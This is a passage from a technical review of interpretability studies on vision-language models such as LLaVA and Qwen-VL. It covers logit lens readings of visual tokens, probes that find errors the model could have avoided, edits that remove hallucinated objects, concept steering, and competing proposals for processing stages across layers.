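*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar gap in a different kind of token, the vectors that some models generate as intermediate steps when reasoning about an image. For each of the four designs they tested, the researchers found at least one way to replace the vectors with uninformative ones and keep roughly the same accuracy.

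A model can also use content that a reading of only the tokens on an object would miss. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how models keep track of the order of coloured squares. The researchers inserted visual tokens from an image with the squares swapped into the model's run on the original image. Inserting only the tokens on the squares didn't reliably change the answer at any layer, but inserting tokens from whole strips of the image, including the background, did. Some of the information about which square was on the left was therefore in background patches, and no single vocabulary item would obviously name it.

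### Wrong answers despite available evidence

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer incorrectly even though their representations contain the evidence for the right answer. The models had to choose an object's colour from 11 options, its material from 15 or its shape from five. For each error, one probe tested whether the model had located the object, and another tested whether the object's patches supported the right attribute.

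The attribute probe is the classifier based on logit lens ranks. For the object, the best probe used attention from the object's name in the question to the patches inside and outside its box. This probe involves the question, so it no longer measures only what the visual tokens contain. An error counts as a failure of utilization if both probes find evidence:

| | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
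| Area under the ROC curve, best pair of probes | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Errors with evidence for the right answer | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| Lower bound | 77.5% | 61.0% |

The pattern was consistent across colour, material and shape.

The lower bound allows for a probe that reports evidence where there is none. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with the evidence present, and let $M = 0$ mean that the probe finds nothing. Errors without the evidence make up a share $1-\mu$, and the probe finds nothing in at least some of them, so

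$$P(M = 0) \;\ge\; (1-\mu)\,P(M = 0 \mid \text{evidence absent})$$

Nobody can observe the last probability directly. Veikherman and colleagues replace it with the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing after they add moderate noise to the object, written $P(M_- = 0)$. This gives

$$\mu \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{P(M = 0)}{P(M_- = 0)}$$

For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of errors. The published bound (1 − 0.156/0.693 ≈ 0.775) implies that this share rose to about 69% with noise. The paper also calculates an upper bound by blurring everything except the object, but treats it as less informative because the blurring barely changed the probe's results.

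The lower bound holds only if the probe finds nothing at least as often when evidence is absent as when the object is noisy. That condition could fail for a wooden table. If its patches contain "table" but no information about the material, the lens may still rank "wood" highly because tables are often wooden. Noise would weaken this false evidence too, because it makes the table itself harder to recognize.

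Visual tokens can also contain evidence for the right answer but stronger evidence for a wrong one. Suppose a traffic light is red, but all four spellings of "green" outrank "red" at its patches, while the other 36 competing entries rank lower. "Red" still scores 36/40, or 0.9, which may be high enough for the probe to detect it. A model that then answers "green" is following the stronger evidence in its visual tokens. Veikherman and colleagues don't report how often the probe also finds evidence for the model's wrong answer, so their results don't show how common this is.

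Some errors may come from the labels. To shorten the list of options, the researchers merged "octagonal" into "triangular" and "off white" into "gray", so the expected shape of a stop sign labelled "octagonal" is "triangular". A probe trained on these labels can learn such conventions, but the model has no access to them. This could inflate the share of errors attributed to utilization.

An intervention by Veikherman and colleagues supports the diagnosis more directly. They added 2 to the attention scores from the question to the object's patches in every head and layer, which multiplies the patches' weights by about 7.4 before all the weights are rescaled to sum to one. This corrected 25.2% of errors with evidence and 12% of errors without it, but made 4.7% of correct answers wrong. The probe evidently identifies errors that are easier to correct. However, the intervention strengthens everything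 on those patches, so it doesn't show that the readable colour word caused the corrections. It also left about three quarters of the supposedly correctable errors uncorrected.

The estimates apply to questions about one attribute of one known object. Veikherman and colleagues expect the method to extend to questions such as "Is the car yellow?", but questions about relations, counts or the overall character of a scene would need new kinds of probe. If a question also requires outside knowledge, such as which company made a car, the model may answer wrongly even if it encodes and uses the image correctly.

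### Removing an object's name from the visual tokens

A more direct way to test use is to change the content itself. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, did this for captions that mention objects missing from the picture. They first used the logit lens to identify these hallucinated objects. An object's internal confidence is the highest probability that the lens gives its name at any visual token in any layer:

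$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\; p(o \mid h_i^l)$$

They compared this score with the probability that the model gave the object's name when writing the caption. These are the areas under the ROC curve for telling real objects from hallucinated ones:

| Model | COCO images | Probability in the caption | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 5,000 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
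| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 500 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cambrian-1-8B | 500 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The visual tokens therefore contain information about whether an object is present, and the model's confidence in its own wording doesn't reflect that information. The score also depends on vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues suspect that "person" gets low scores because the lens often gives more specific words for people, such as "skier" or "girl".

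To remove an object, they give its name to the language model as plain text and take the hidden state $t$ at the last word piece. They then edit every visual token $h$ that points at least partly in the same direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{h \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\,t \qquad \text{if } h \cdot t > 0$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes the component along $t$ exactly. For LLaVA-1.5, $\alpha$ was 3.5, and the edit applied a vector from layer 21 to layer 19. If a token's component along "chair" was 2, it became 2 − 3.5 × 2 = −5, which pushed the token well away from "chair". InstructBLIP worked best with $\alpha = 1.5$ and edits in layer 1.

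Removing objects one at a time made 86.0% of hallucinated objects disappear from LLaVA's captions, but only 6.9% of real ones. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 83.3% and 16.2%.

Targeting all of an image's hallucinated objects together removed 72.8% of them from LLaVA's captions, but the total number of hallucinated objects fell by only 23%, from 4,372 to 3,348. The edited captions must have introduced many new ones. The number of real objects hardly changed.

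These runs used human annotations to identify the hallucinations. In a more practical test on 500 images, the researchers edited out every object whose internal confidence fell below a threshold. Compared with ordinary beam search, this reduced the number of hallucinated objects from 583 to 444 in LLaVA and from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP. The share of captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 52.4% to 42.0% in LLaVA and from 53.4% to 43.8% in InstructBLIP. (The paper's table seems to have the headings of its two CHAIR columns swapped.) In LLaVA-NeXT, this share fell from 23.8% to 17.2%, with no loss of real objects.

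The edits clearly affect what the model writes, but they are weak evidence that it uses the words the lens shows. They work best on hallucinated objects, which have low internal confidence, and mostly fail to remove real objects, whose names the lens shows more clearly. Jiang and colleagues attribute this difference to the weaker presence of hallucinated objects in the visual tokens. Real objects could also survive because their content has reached the text positions before layer 19, or because the model recognizes them from parts of the hidden state that the edits don't change.

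Hallucinations may also be so easy to remove that many different edits would work. Editing out real objects raised the number of hallucinated ones in LLaVA's captions from 4,372 to 4,583, which counts against the idea that disturbing the visual tokens generally reduces hallucinations. But new hallucinations could have replaced the old ones, and Jiang and colleagues report no test with an unrelated direction of the same size.

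Later work has mostly revised the detection result. According to *GLSim* (2025), internal confidence can be high for hallucinated objects because a single misleading patch is enough to produce a high maximum. Its detector, which compares the object's name with both the whole image and individual regions, improved the area under the ROC curve by 10.8 percentage points. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) reports an area of 0.766 for its detector and 0.749 for the best older method it tested, which used attention to the image. Internal confidence was also among the older methods tested. *Instruction Lens Score* (2026) describes another method, EAZY, which looks for visual tokens that trigger a hallucinated object by finding those with unusually large attention weights.

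Veikherman and colleagues also tested whether internal confidence is higher inside an object's box than outside it. The areas under the curve were 0.53 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.58 for Qwen2.5-VL, close to guessing. The region outside the box usually has many more patches, so its maximum is more likely to be high by chance. Jiang and colleagues had earlier obtained good outlines of objects by comparing individual patches. Their pixel accuracy was 76.2%, against 67.3% for maps based on the model's attention. The lens can evidently help to locate an object even when the maximum over a whole region is uninformative.

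### Adding a concept instead

Steering tests whether adding a concept to a hidden state makes the model mention it. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used 100 pairs of images for each concept, one image with the concept and one without. At layer $l$, they averaged the difference between the hidden states at the last position and added the result to the model's hidden state for a new image:

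$$v_c^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_n^l(x_i^+) - h_n^l(x_i^-)\right), \qquad h^l \leftarrow h^l + \alpha\, v_c^l$$

For "cat", $x_i^+$ might be a photograph of a cat on a sofa and $x_i^-$ the same photograph with the cat edited out. They set $\alpha$ to 1, repeated the test at every layer, and had GPT-4o judge whether the new description expressed the concept. To find the most effective layer, they used a second measure, the similarity in meaning between the description and the concept. The results for Gemma 3 were:

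| Concept | Examples | Most effective layers | Best success rate, 4B | Best success rate, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Cat, apple | Two peaks, in the middle and at the end | 59.6% | 63.9% |
| Visual style | Cartoon, Picasso | Spread across the network | 15.4% | 20.0% |
| Emotion | Happiness, disgust | Middle | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Abstract concept | Justice, danger | Late | 30.4% | 36.0% |

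The two sizes of Gemma 3 had similar patterns, but Qwen and LLaVA-OneVision differed. Deng and colleagues interpret the first entity peak as visual recognition and the second as the result of gradual refinement. They ruled out some alternative explanations because the entities that peaked in the middle and those that peaked late didn't differ noticeably in word meaning or concept vectors.

The late peaks might have a simpler cause. Near the output, the hidden state at the last position is close to a prediction of the next word. A difference vector taken there can therefore include a component that favors the word "cat", and adding it back directly makes that word more likely.

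The comparison between entities and abstract concepts is also uneven. Entity pairs differ in one object, whereas the abstract pairs contrast unrelated photographs, such as doves with battlefields for "peace". Asking the model to describe the emotional atmosphere also encourages emotion words, while steering it toward "cat" requires it to mention a cat that isn't in the scene. Emotions may therefore be easier to steer for reasons unrelated to how the model stores them.

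Deng and colleagues tested whether the emotion vectors are specific. Each vector raised the scores of its own emotion's words most, and anger, disgust and fear hardly activated one another. This is good evidence that the vectors carry more than a general negative mood.

A higher logit for a word doesn't guarantee that the model will write it. On a plain white image, steering raised the entity's logit more than on natural scenes or random noise, but the model rarely mentioned the entity. When a concept vector was subtracted, the model mentioned the object less, even though the exponential of the object's logit grew by a factor of a million or more. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention to the image compensates for the missing concept. Alternatively, the subtraction may have raised the logits of many words at once, in which case the object's probability could have fallen while its logit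 rose.

The experiments with geometry problems come closer to testing whether a model uses the content it has. The researchers extracted a vector for auxiliary lines, the extra lines that help to solve a problem. Adding this vector raised the scores of words for relations, such as "parallel", but not of words for actions, such as "connect". Accuracy improved by only 1.6% in Gemma 3 27B, the best of the three models. So a concept can affect how a model describes a drawing without helping it much to solve the problem.

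All these vectors come from the last position, after attention has collected content from the image. The experiments therefore show at which layers a concept can influence the wording, but not where visual tokens hold it or whether the lens would read it there.

### What would connect a reading to the answer

Suppose the logit lens gives "dog" on the dog's head from layer 20 onward. To test whether this reading is part of the mechanism that produces the answer "dog", a researcher should edit the exact direction that the lens reads. Because normalization multiplies each entry by a gain $g$, that direction is the unembedding column adjusted by the gains:

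$$u = g \odot w_{\text{dog}}, \qquad h' = h - \frac{h \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\,u$$

After this edit, the logit of "dog" at that position is zero. If the model still answers "dog" with the same confidence, it didn't need this one readable component for its answer. Jiang and colleagues instead subtracted a hidden state of the object's name, which may contain much more than the logit lens shows.

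Editing the readable content should have a specific effect. Removing "dog" from the dog's patches should make the model less likely to mention the dog without changing its description of the lawn or disrupting its grammar, and replacing "dog" with "cat" should make the model say "cat". The replacement experiments by Kravets and colleagues come close to this standard, but they worked well only in models trained to align visual tokens with text features.

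An edit to the hidden state needs a control, because any large change can disrupt an answer. A random direction is the easiest control and the weakest. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so it may miss everything the model uses. The direction of another plausible object, such as "bench", is a stricter control. Both edits must change the hidden state by the same distance, since subtracting a component that is barely present does almost nothing.

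The edit must also affect the output when applied at the layer where the word is readable. If a word first becomes readable at layer 20, an effect from an edit at layer 5 wouldn't show that the model uses that word. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a word that first becomes readable around layer 25 could still affect captions, but it could hardly affect short answers, because the model no longer needs the visual tokens for those by then.

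If the edit has no effect, the text positions may already have copied the dog's content in earlier layers. Repeating the edit while blocking attention from text to the dog's patches in those layers would largely prevent this copying. For this test to work, the model must still answer correctly with the block alone.

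## Proposed stages of visual processing compared

Several research groups divide a model's layers into stages, such as visual grounding, reasoning and answer formatting. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, they have proposed boundaries at layers 4, 10, 13, 15, 18 and 20, among others. Some of these boundaries conflict, while others mark different events.

### What a stage claim must specify

The claim that a model recognizes a dog at layer 18 can't be checked unless we know which position the researchers examined and what they measured, such as influence on the answer or readability. The position matters because a visual token on the dog's head, a word of the question and the last position may each hold "dog" from a different layer onward.

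The claim also needs a rule for placing the boundary. Suppose a probe's accuracy rises steadily from 20% at layer 8 to a plateau of 90% at layer 20. The boundary falls at layer 14 if it is defined as the point where accuracy passes 50%, and at layer 20 if it is where accuracy comes within five points of the plateau, but neither layer marks a change in what the model does.

Finally, a stage should appear in other tasks and models, at a similar depth or at least in the same order. The cliff layer is not a fixed boundary by this criterion, because it ranges from layer 12 to layer 24 depending on the dataset. *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026), which masks visual information layer by layer in seven models, describes a late "review" phase in which visual information becomes active again before the output. But the paper attributes this phase only to some models, including LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT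 and InstructBLIP.

### Changing the question while the picture stays the same

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, propose the most detailed set of stages. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B photographs of dogs and asked whether the image showed an animal, keeping only the photographs for which it answered "yes". At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the dog's breed from the hidden state at the last position. The question doesn't mention breed, so they could use breed to track image content.

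They then tested the same classifiers on new photographs with altered questions:

| Change | Example | Effect on breed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "show" becomes "feature" | Little in layers 1–4, a growing loss in layers 5–13 (about 40% at layer 13), then recovery |
| Concept | "animal" becomes "plane", so the answer is "no" | A loss that persists in the deep layers |
| Answer format | "yes or no" becomes "1 or 0" | Similar to wording before layer 12, a rise in layers 12–15, then a decline |

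From these results, Yu and Lee infer that visual grounding happens in layers 1–4, lexical integration in 5–13, semantic reasoning in 12–15 and answer formatting after that. The middle ranges overlap because they come from different tests. At layer 13, changing the verb greatly reduces accuracy, while accuracy with the new answer format is already rising. Their summary removes the overlap by ending lexical integration at layer 11, but layers 12 and 13 still fit both descriptions.

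LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3 gave similar results. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, accuracy was insensitive to wording only in layer 1. Integration continued through layer 10, reasoning lasted until about layer 20, and answer formatting took up the remaining layers. Yu and Lee attribute the shift to the architecture of the language model. They may be right, but Qwen2-VL also differs from the LLaVA models in its visual tokens and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

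The names of the stages claim more than the classifiers can show. Suppose the new wording adds the same vector $\delta$ to the last position's hidden state $h$ for every photograph. If $w_c$ is the classifier's weight vector for breed $c$, the breed's score becomes

$$w_c \cdot (h + \delta) = w_c \cdot h + w_c \cdot \delta$$

The last term is the same for every photograph but differs between breeds. It could make the classifier label every dog a beagle, even though the hidden states still distinguish the breeds perfectly. A loss of accuracy therefore shows that the wording has affected the last position, but not that the model has combined the wording with the image. Retraining the classifiers on the new wording would help to distinguish these two effects.

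The stability in layers 1–4 has a similarly simple explanation. The last token is the same in every version of the prompt, and the changed word may not have affected it yet. The stability therefore doesn't show that the model is grounding anything visually.

LLaVA-1.5-7B kept most of its performance when Palacios and colleagues made the visual tokens skip the first six layers, so any visual grounding in those layers is largely unnecessary.

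### Information that only the combination provides

Two studies from 2026 define stages with partial information decomposition (PID), which divides the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts. These are redundant information, which is available from either source; the unique information in each source, which the other lacks; and synergistic information, which is available only from both together.

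Suppose a photograph shows either a dog or a cat, and the question is either "Is this a dog?" or "Is this a cat?", with all four combinations equally common. The photograph alone leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, and so does the question alone, but together they determine the answer. This is the exclusive-or function with its outputs reversed, and all the information about the answer is therefore synergistic.

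Write $V$ for the visual source, $L$ for the language source and $Y$ for the answer. The mutual information $I(V;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $V$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The four parts satisfy

$$I(V,L;Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S, \qquad I(V;Y) = R + U_V, \qquad I(L;Y) = R + U_L$$

Here $R$ is redundant information, $U_V$ and $U_L$ are the information unique to $V$ and to $L$, and $S$ is synergy. In the example, $I(V;Y)$ and $I(L;Y)$ are both zero and $I(V,L;Y)$ is one bit. Since no part can be negative, $S$ must be one bit and the others zero. In general, three equations can't determine four unknowns, so researchers need an additional definition, usually of redundancy.

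*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) reports a jump in synergy at the last layer, while *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) reports that synergy stays small throughout. Both papers study LLaVA-1.5-7B but choose different sources.

Xiu and colleagues use the original image and text embeddings as sources at every layer, so only the target changes. Wu and colleagues instead use each layer's hidden states at the visual and question positions. Once the question positions have collected the content of the photograph, they contain both facts needed to answer "Is this a dog?". The answer still carries one bit of synergy under the first method, but under the second that bit is now unique to language, because the question positions predict the answer on their own.

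Low synergy in the second study is therefore expected if the model combines image and question at the question positions. Wu and colleagues take this result as evidence that models translate visual information into language rather than fuse the two, but their measure can't distinguish translation from fusion that has already happened.

### Three phases seen through the logit lens

Xiu and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer to obtain the probability of each option in multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMBench, a general test, and PMC-VQA, a test on medical images. To estimate what one modality contributes alone, they replaced the embeddings of the other with random noise of matching mean and spread.

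One proposal divides processing into three phases. Information about the answer emerges in the middle to late layers. Language-unique information then builds up and peaks at the second-to-last layer. At the last layer, language-unique information drops sharply while synergy jumps, a change interpreted as a decisive fusion of image and text. In LLaVA-1.5, synergy also has an earlier peak.

The analysis began with six models but excluded Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B because the logit lens gave no meaningful intermediate predictions for them. Of the other four, InternVL3-2B lacked the final drop in language-unique information. The complete pattern appears in three of the six models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The two excluded models presumably also combine images with questions at some depth, so their exclusion suggests that the phases describe when the lens can decode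 an answer as much as when the model forms one.

The start of the first phase could also be an artifact of the method. If the answer options' total probability is below 0.3, Xiu and colleagues give each option equal probability, to avoid treating a near-random guess as a confident choice. In shallow layers, the lens will usually give the option letters almost no probability. If the rule also applied there, the options would get equal probabilities for every question, and all four kinds of information would be zero. "Information emerges" would then mean that the option letters' total probability had passed the threshold. Xiu and colleagues found stable results for thresholds of 0.2 to 0.4, but they report this check only for final answers.

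Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply PID to video and audio in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*. They warn of a related problem, that a hard cutoff can cause abrupt changes unrelated to the evidence, so they move uncertain predictions gradually towards equal probabilities. They also broadly reproduce the layer pattern that Xiu and colleagues found, which is evidence that the pattern is repeatable. But they use the same kind of estimator, so their result isn't an independent test of what the phases mean.

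Palacios and colleagues trained a linear classifier (a probe) at the last position to predict the answers to multiple-choice questions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probe's accuracy levelled off around layer 14, at about the full model's accuracy, while the logit lens's accuracy rose later. The answer was therefore available long before the final jump in synergy. Removing the visual tokens many layers before the end also leaves accuracy intact. The last layer is thus more likely to be converting an existing answer into the required letter than fusing image and text for the first time.

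### Language-unique information after layer 20

Wu and colleagues average the hidden states over all visual positions and over all question positions, compress both averages, and estimate how well they predict the answer. They don't use the logit lens. They used the same six types of GQA question that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used for attention knockout, with at least 900 correctly answered questions per type.

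One proposal divides the layers into three stages: visual injection in layers 0–10, consolidation in layers 10–20, and language-dominant decision formation in layers 20–32. Vision-unique information is highest at layer 0 or 1 and then declines. Language-unique information typically dips around layer 13, starts rising sharply around layer 19, and reaches about 82% of the total at the end. The curves for LLaVA-1.6-7B are nearly the same.

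The boundary at layer 10 doesn't match any of these turning points. "Visual injection" is also an odd name for a stage in which vision-unique information is highest at or just after the input. The decline in vision-unique information could mean that the question positions have copied the content. Copying leaves the original in place, so it would make vision-unique information redundant, not language-unique.

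The estimates themselves have serious problems. The total averages about 22 bits, enough to distinguish more than four million equally likely answers, although some of the questions offer only two options. The paper also defines redundancy as the smaller of $I(V;Y)$ and $I(L;Y)$:

$$R = \min\{I(V;Y),\, I(L;Y)\}$$

Subtracting $R$ from both quantities must leave at least one kind of unique information at zero. But for questions that offer two categories, the final-layer results include 15.40 bits unique to language and 5.31 bits unique to vision, so the actual calculation must differ from the published formula. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values. They also say that synergy ends below 2% of the total, but their results for LLaVA-1.5 average about 6%.

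To test their account, they blocked attention from the question to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that this would raise vision-unique information, synergy and the total. All three rose for two of the six question types, those about spatial relations and about whether either of two objects is present.

Closing this route raised language-unique information for three question types, by up to 9.5%, and lowered it by at most 3.3% for the others. With the route closed, the question positions should hold almost nothing about the photograph, so language-unique information should have fallen sharply if it consisted mainly of translated visual evidence.

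The wording of the question may explain this. For example, "Is the apple red or green?" rules out nearly every answer, so the question positions can predict a great deal without visual content. The late rise in language-unique information may therefore reflect how the model represents the question. The block covered every layer at once, so it can't be used to test any of the proposed boundaries.

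### Words that settle around layers 18–20

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models*, tracked how LLaVA-1.5-7B produced each word of a description. They applied the logit lens, which they call early exit, to the position that predicts the next word at every layer.

The probability of the eventual word stayed near zero in shallow layers and rose sharply around layer 20, at what they call the critical layers. They also compared the complete word probabilities $p_l$ and $p_{l+1}$ of adjacent layers, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

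$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_l, p_{l+1}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_l \,\Vert\, a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{l+1} \,\Vert\, a), \qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_l + p_{l+1})$$

The divergence is zero when the two layers give identical probabilities. It was large in shallow layers and fell to nearly zero around layer 18. For some words, mostly informative ones such as "boy" and "standing", it rose again in later layers, called the mutation layers. In several hallucinations, the correct word was more probable than the wrong one until those layers. In one of them, "dog" then became more probable than the correct word, "sheep".

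Wang and colleagues divide this process into stages of rapid evolution, stabilization and mutation. They suggest that the mutation layers add knowledge the language model learned from text, and that this knowledge can override what the image shows.

The evidence for the first of these stages depends most on the logit lens. Large differences between shallow layers might reflect rapid processing, or the lens might be returning unrelated fragments at each layer because it can't decode the hidden states yet.

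Experiments that skipped layers gave some independent support for the later stages. When the model jumped from the critical layers to the mutation layers, its descriptions kept their meaning, including the hallucinations. Skipping only the mutation layers corrected some errors, for example by replacing "toothbrush" with "food". But jumping from the critical layers to the last five layers produced very different descriptions with more hallucinations. The layers after the critical ones are therefore still needed, although any one part of them may be dispensable. These results come from a few example descriptions, without overall error rates.

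Wang and colleagues believe the pattern is specific to multimodal input because they didn't see it when they gave the language model a text-only question, but they describe only one such question. Predictions also settle early in the text-only GPT-2, so at least the stabilization doesn't require an image.

### The accounts side by side

The table converts layer numbers into relative depth, where 0 is the input and 1 is the last layer. The model is LLaVA-1.5-7B unless the table names another.

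| Account | Positions | Measure | Event | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-13B | Question | Attention knockout | Transfer of general, then specific content | 0–4 and 10 of 40 | 0–0.10 and 0.25 |
| Palacios and colleagues | Visual | Skipping five layers at a time | Largest loss of performance | About 8 of 32 | 0.25 |
| *VisiPruner* | Text | Merging attention to the image | Detailed image content becomes necessary | About 9 of 32 | 0.28 |
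| Palacios and colleagues | Last | Linear classifier | Accuracy levels off | About 14 of 32 | 0.44 |
| Yu and Lee | Last | Breed classifier with altered questions | Ends of grounding, integration and reasoning | 4, 11–13 and 15 of 32 | 0.13, 0.34–0.41 and 0.47 |
| Yu and Lee, Qwen2-VL-7B | Last | Breed classifier with altered questions | Ends of grounding, integration and reasoning | 1, 10 and 20 of 28 | 0.04, 0.36 and 0.71 |
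| Zhang and colleagues | Visual | Truncation | Cliff layers for ScienceQA, TextVQA and POPE | 12, 18 and 24 of 32 | 0.38, 0.56 and 0.75 |
| Wu and colleagues | Visual and question | PID of hidden states | Ends of injection and consolidation | 10 and 20 of 32 | 0.31 and 0.63 |
| Wang and colleagues | Positions that predict the next word | Logit lens | Critical layers | 18–20 of 32 | 0.56–0.63 |
| Venhoff and colleagues, Gemma-2-2b-it with CLIP | Visual | Sparse autoencoders | Match with text features settles | 18 of 26 | 0.69 |
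| Neo and colleagues | Visual | Logit lens | Most object names | 25.7 of 33 | 0.78 |
| Xiu and colleagues | Last | PID with the logit lens | Synergy jumps | Last layer | 1.00 |

The findings agree best on short answers, between a quarter and just under halfway through the network. Skipping layers for the visual tokens does the most damage around layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and merging attention begins to remove necessary content around layer 9. By about layer 14, a linear classifier can read the answer at the last position. Yu and Lee's reasoning stage, whatever its right name, ends at layer 15, which fits this sequence well. These methods intervene in different ways or train their own classifiers, so they are unlikely to share an error.

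The depth of this region varies between models. In InternVL2-8B, skipping did the most damage around layer 12, and the classifier's performance levelled off around layer 16. In OneVision-4B, the corresponding layers were about 16 and 20. The order was the same in both models, which supports a general sequence more strongly than fixed boundaries.

Three findings fall at layers 18–20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but they describe different events. The critical layers are where the next word of a description becomes readable. The sharp rise in language-unique information concerns the average of the question positions. The cliff for TextVQA is where questions about writing in the image no longer require visual tokens. In captioning, the visual tokens matter until about layer 30, so a readable next word at layer 20 doesn't mean that the model has finished using the image.

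The transition in Gemma is also at layer 18, but that is proportionally deeper in the model, and the transition concerns the visual positions. The peak in object names comes later still. Both findings are consistent with the answer being available at the last position by layer 14, because attention can extract the information needed at text positions from visual tokens before those tokens resemble text.

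### Boundaries with support beyond the logit lens

The boundaries with the least independent support are the start of Xiu and colleagues' first phase, their final fusion, and the end of Wang and colleagues' rapid evolution. Object names do peak in the logit lens readings of LLaVA-1.5, but visual content is present before that peak, since LatentLens finds fitting words much earlier. Skipping layers gives some support for the mutation layers, but only in examples.

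The cliff layers come from an intervention and don't depend on hidden states being readable, so they are good evidence of when a task stops requiring visual tokens. The same is true of the start of necessary transfer around layer 9, at least on GQA. The earlier transfer of general image content, which Zhang, Yadav and colleagues infer from knockout, is less certain, because merging attention removes most of the damage that knockout causes there. Yu and Lee's boundaries don't depend on the logit lens either, but their probe alone can't show that the early layers ground the image or that the later ones reason about it.

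### Gradual change that looks like stages

The softmax can turn steady progress into an apparent jump. Suppose the logit of "dog" rises by 0.6 at every layer, while 32,000 other vocabulary items keep a logit of zero. At layer $l$, the probability of "dog" is

$$p_l = \frac{e^{0.6\,l}}{e^{0.6\,l} + 32{,}000}$$

This gives 4% at layer 12, 46% at layer 17 and 94% at layer 22. A plot of these probabilities would show little change in the early layers, a sudden transition and then a stable late stage, even though every layer contributed equally. The critical layers that Wang and colleagues found closely resemble this pattern. Plotting the logits, or the logit gap between the two leading words, would show whether any layer makes an unusually large contribution.

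Their own plots of the hidden states suggest continuity. They used t-SNE to reduce the vectors to a low-dimensional map, where the states for each word moved outward along a nearly straight path from layer to layer, though for some words the shallow and deep states formed separate clusters. They take the wider spread between images after the critical layers as further evidence of a boundary. But t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close together and can distort larger distances, so neither the straight paths nor the gaps are reliable evidence.

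Conversely, slow change can be mistaken for no change. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) describes layers 1–10 as stable because visual tokens remain very similar from one layer to the next. Suppose a visual token has length 50 and each layer adds a vector of length 5, always in the same direction and at right angles to the original token. The cosine between neighbouring layers never falls below 0.99, but after ten layers the token has turned by 45 degrees. The paper also reports that moving early visual states directly into late layers barely changed the output distribution. This result is better evidence than the similarity between neighbouring layers that the changes mattered little.

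A curve that reverses is harder to explain by a single gradual trend. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Palacios and colleagues found that hidden states at the last position grouped first by the content of the answer and later by its letter. The accuracy that Yu and Lee measured with the new answer format also rose and then fell. Both results suggest that the model first works out an answer and then puts it into the required form. But the two processes could overlap over many layers, with the second slowly overtaking the first, so even a clear peak doesn't establish a sharp boundary between them.
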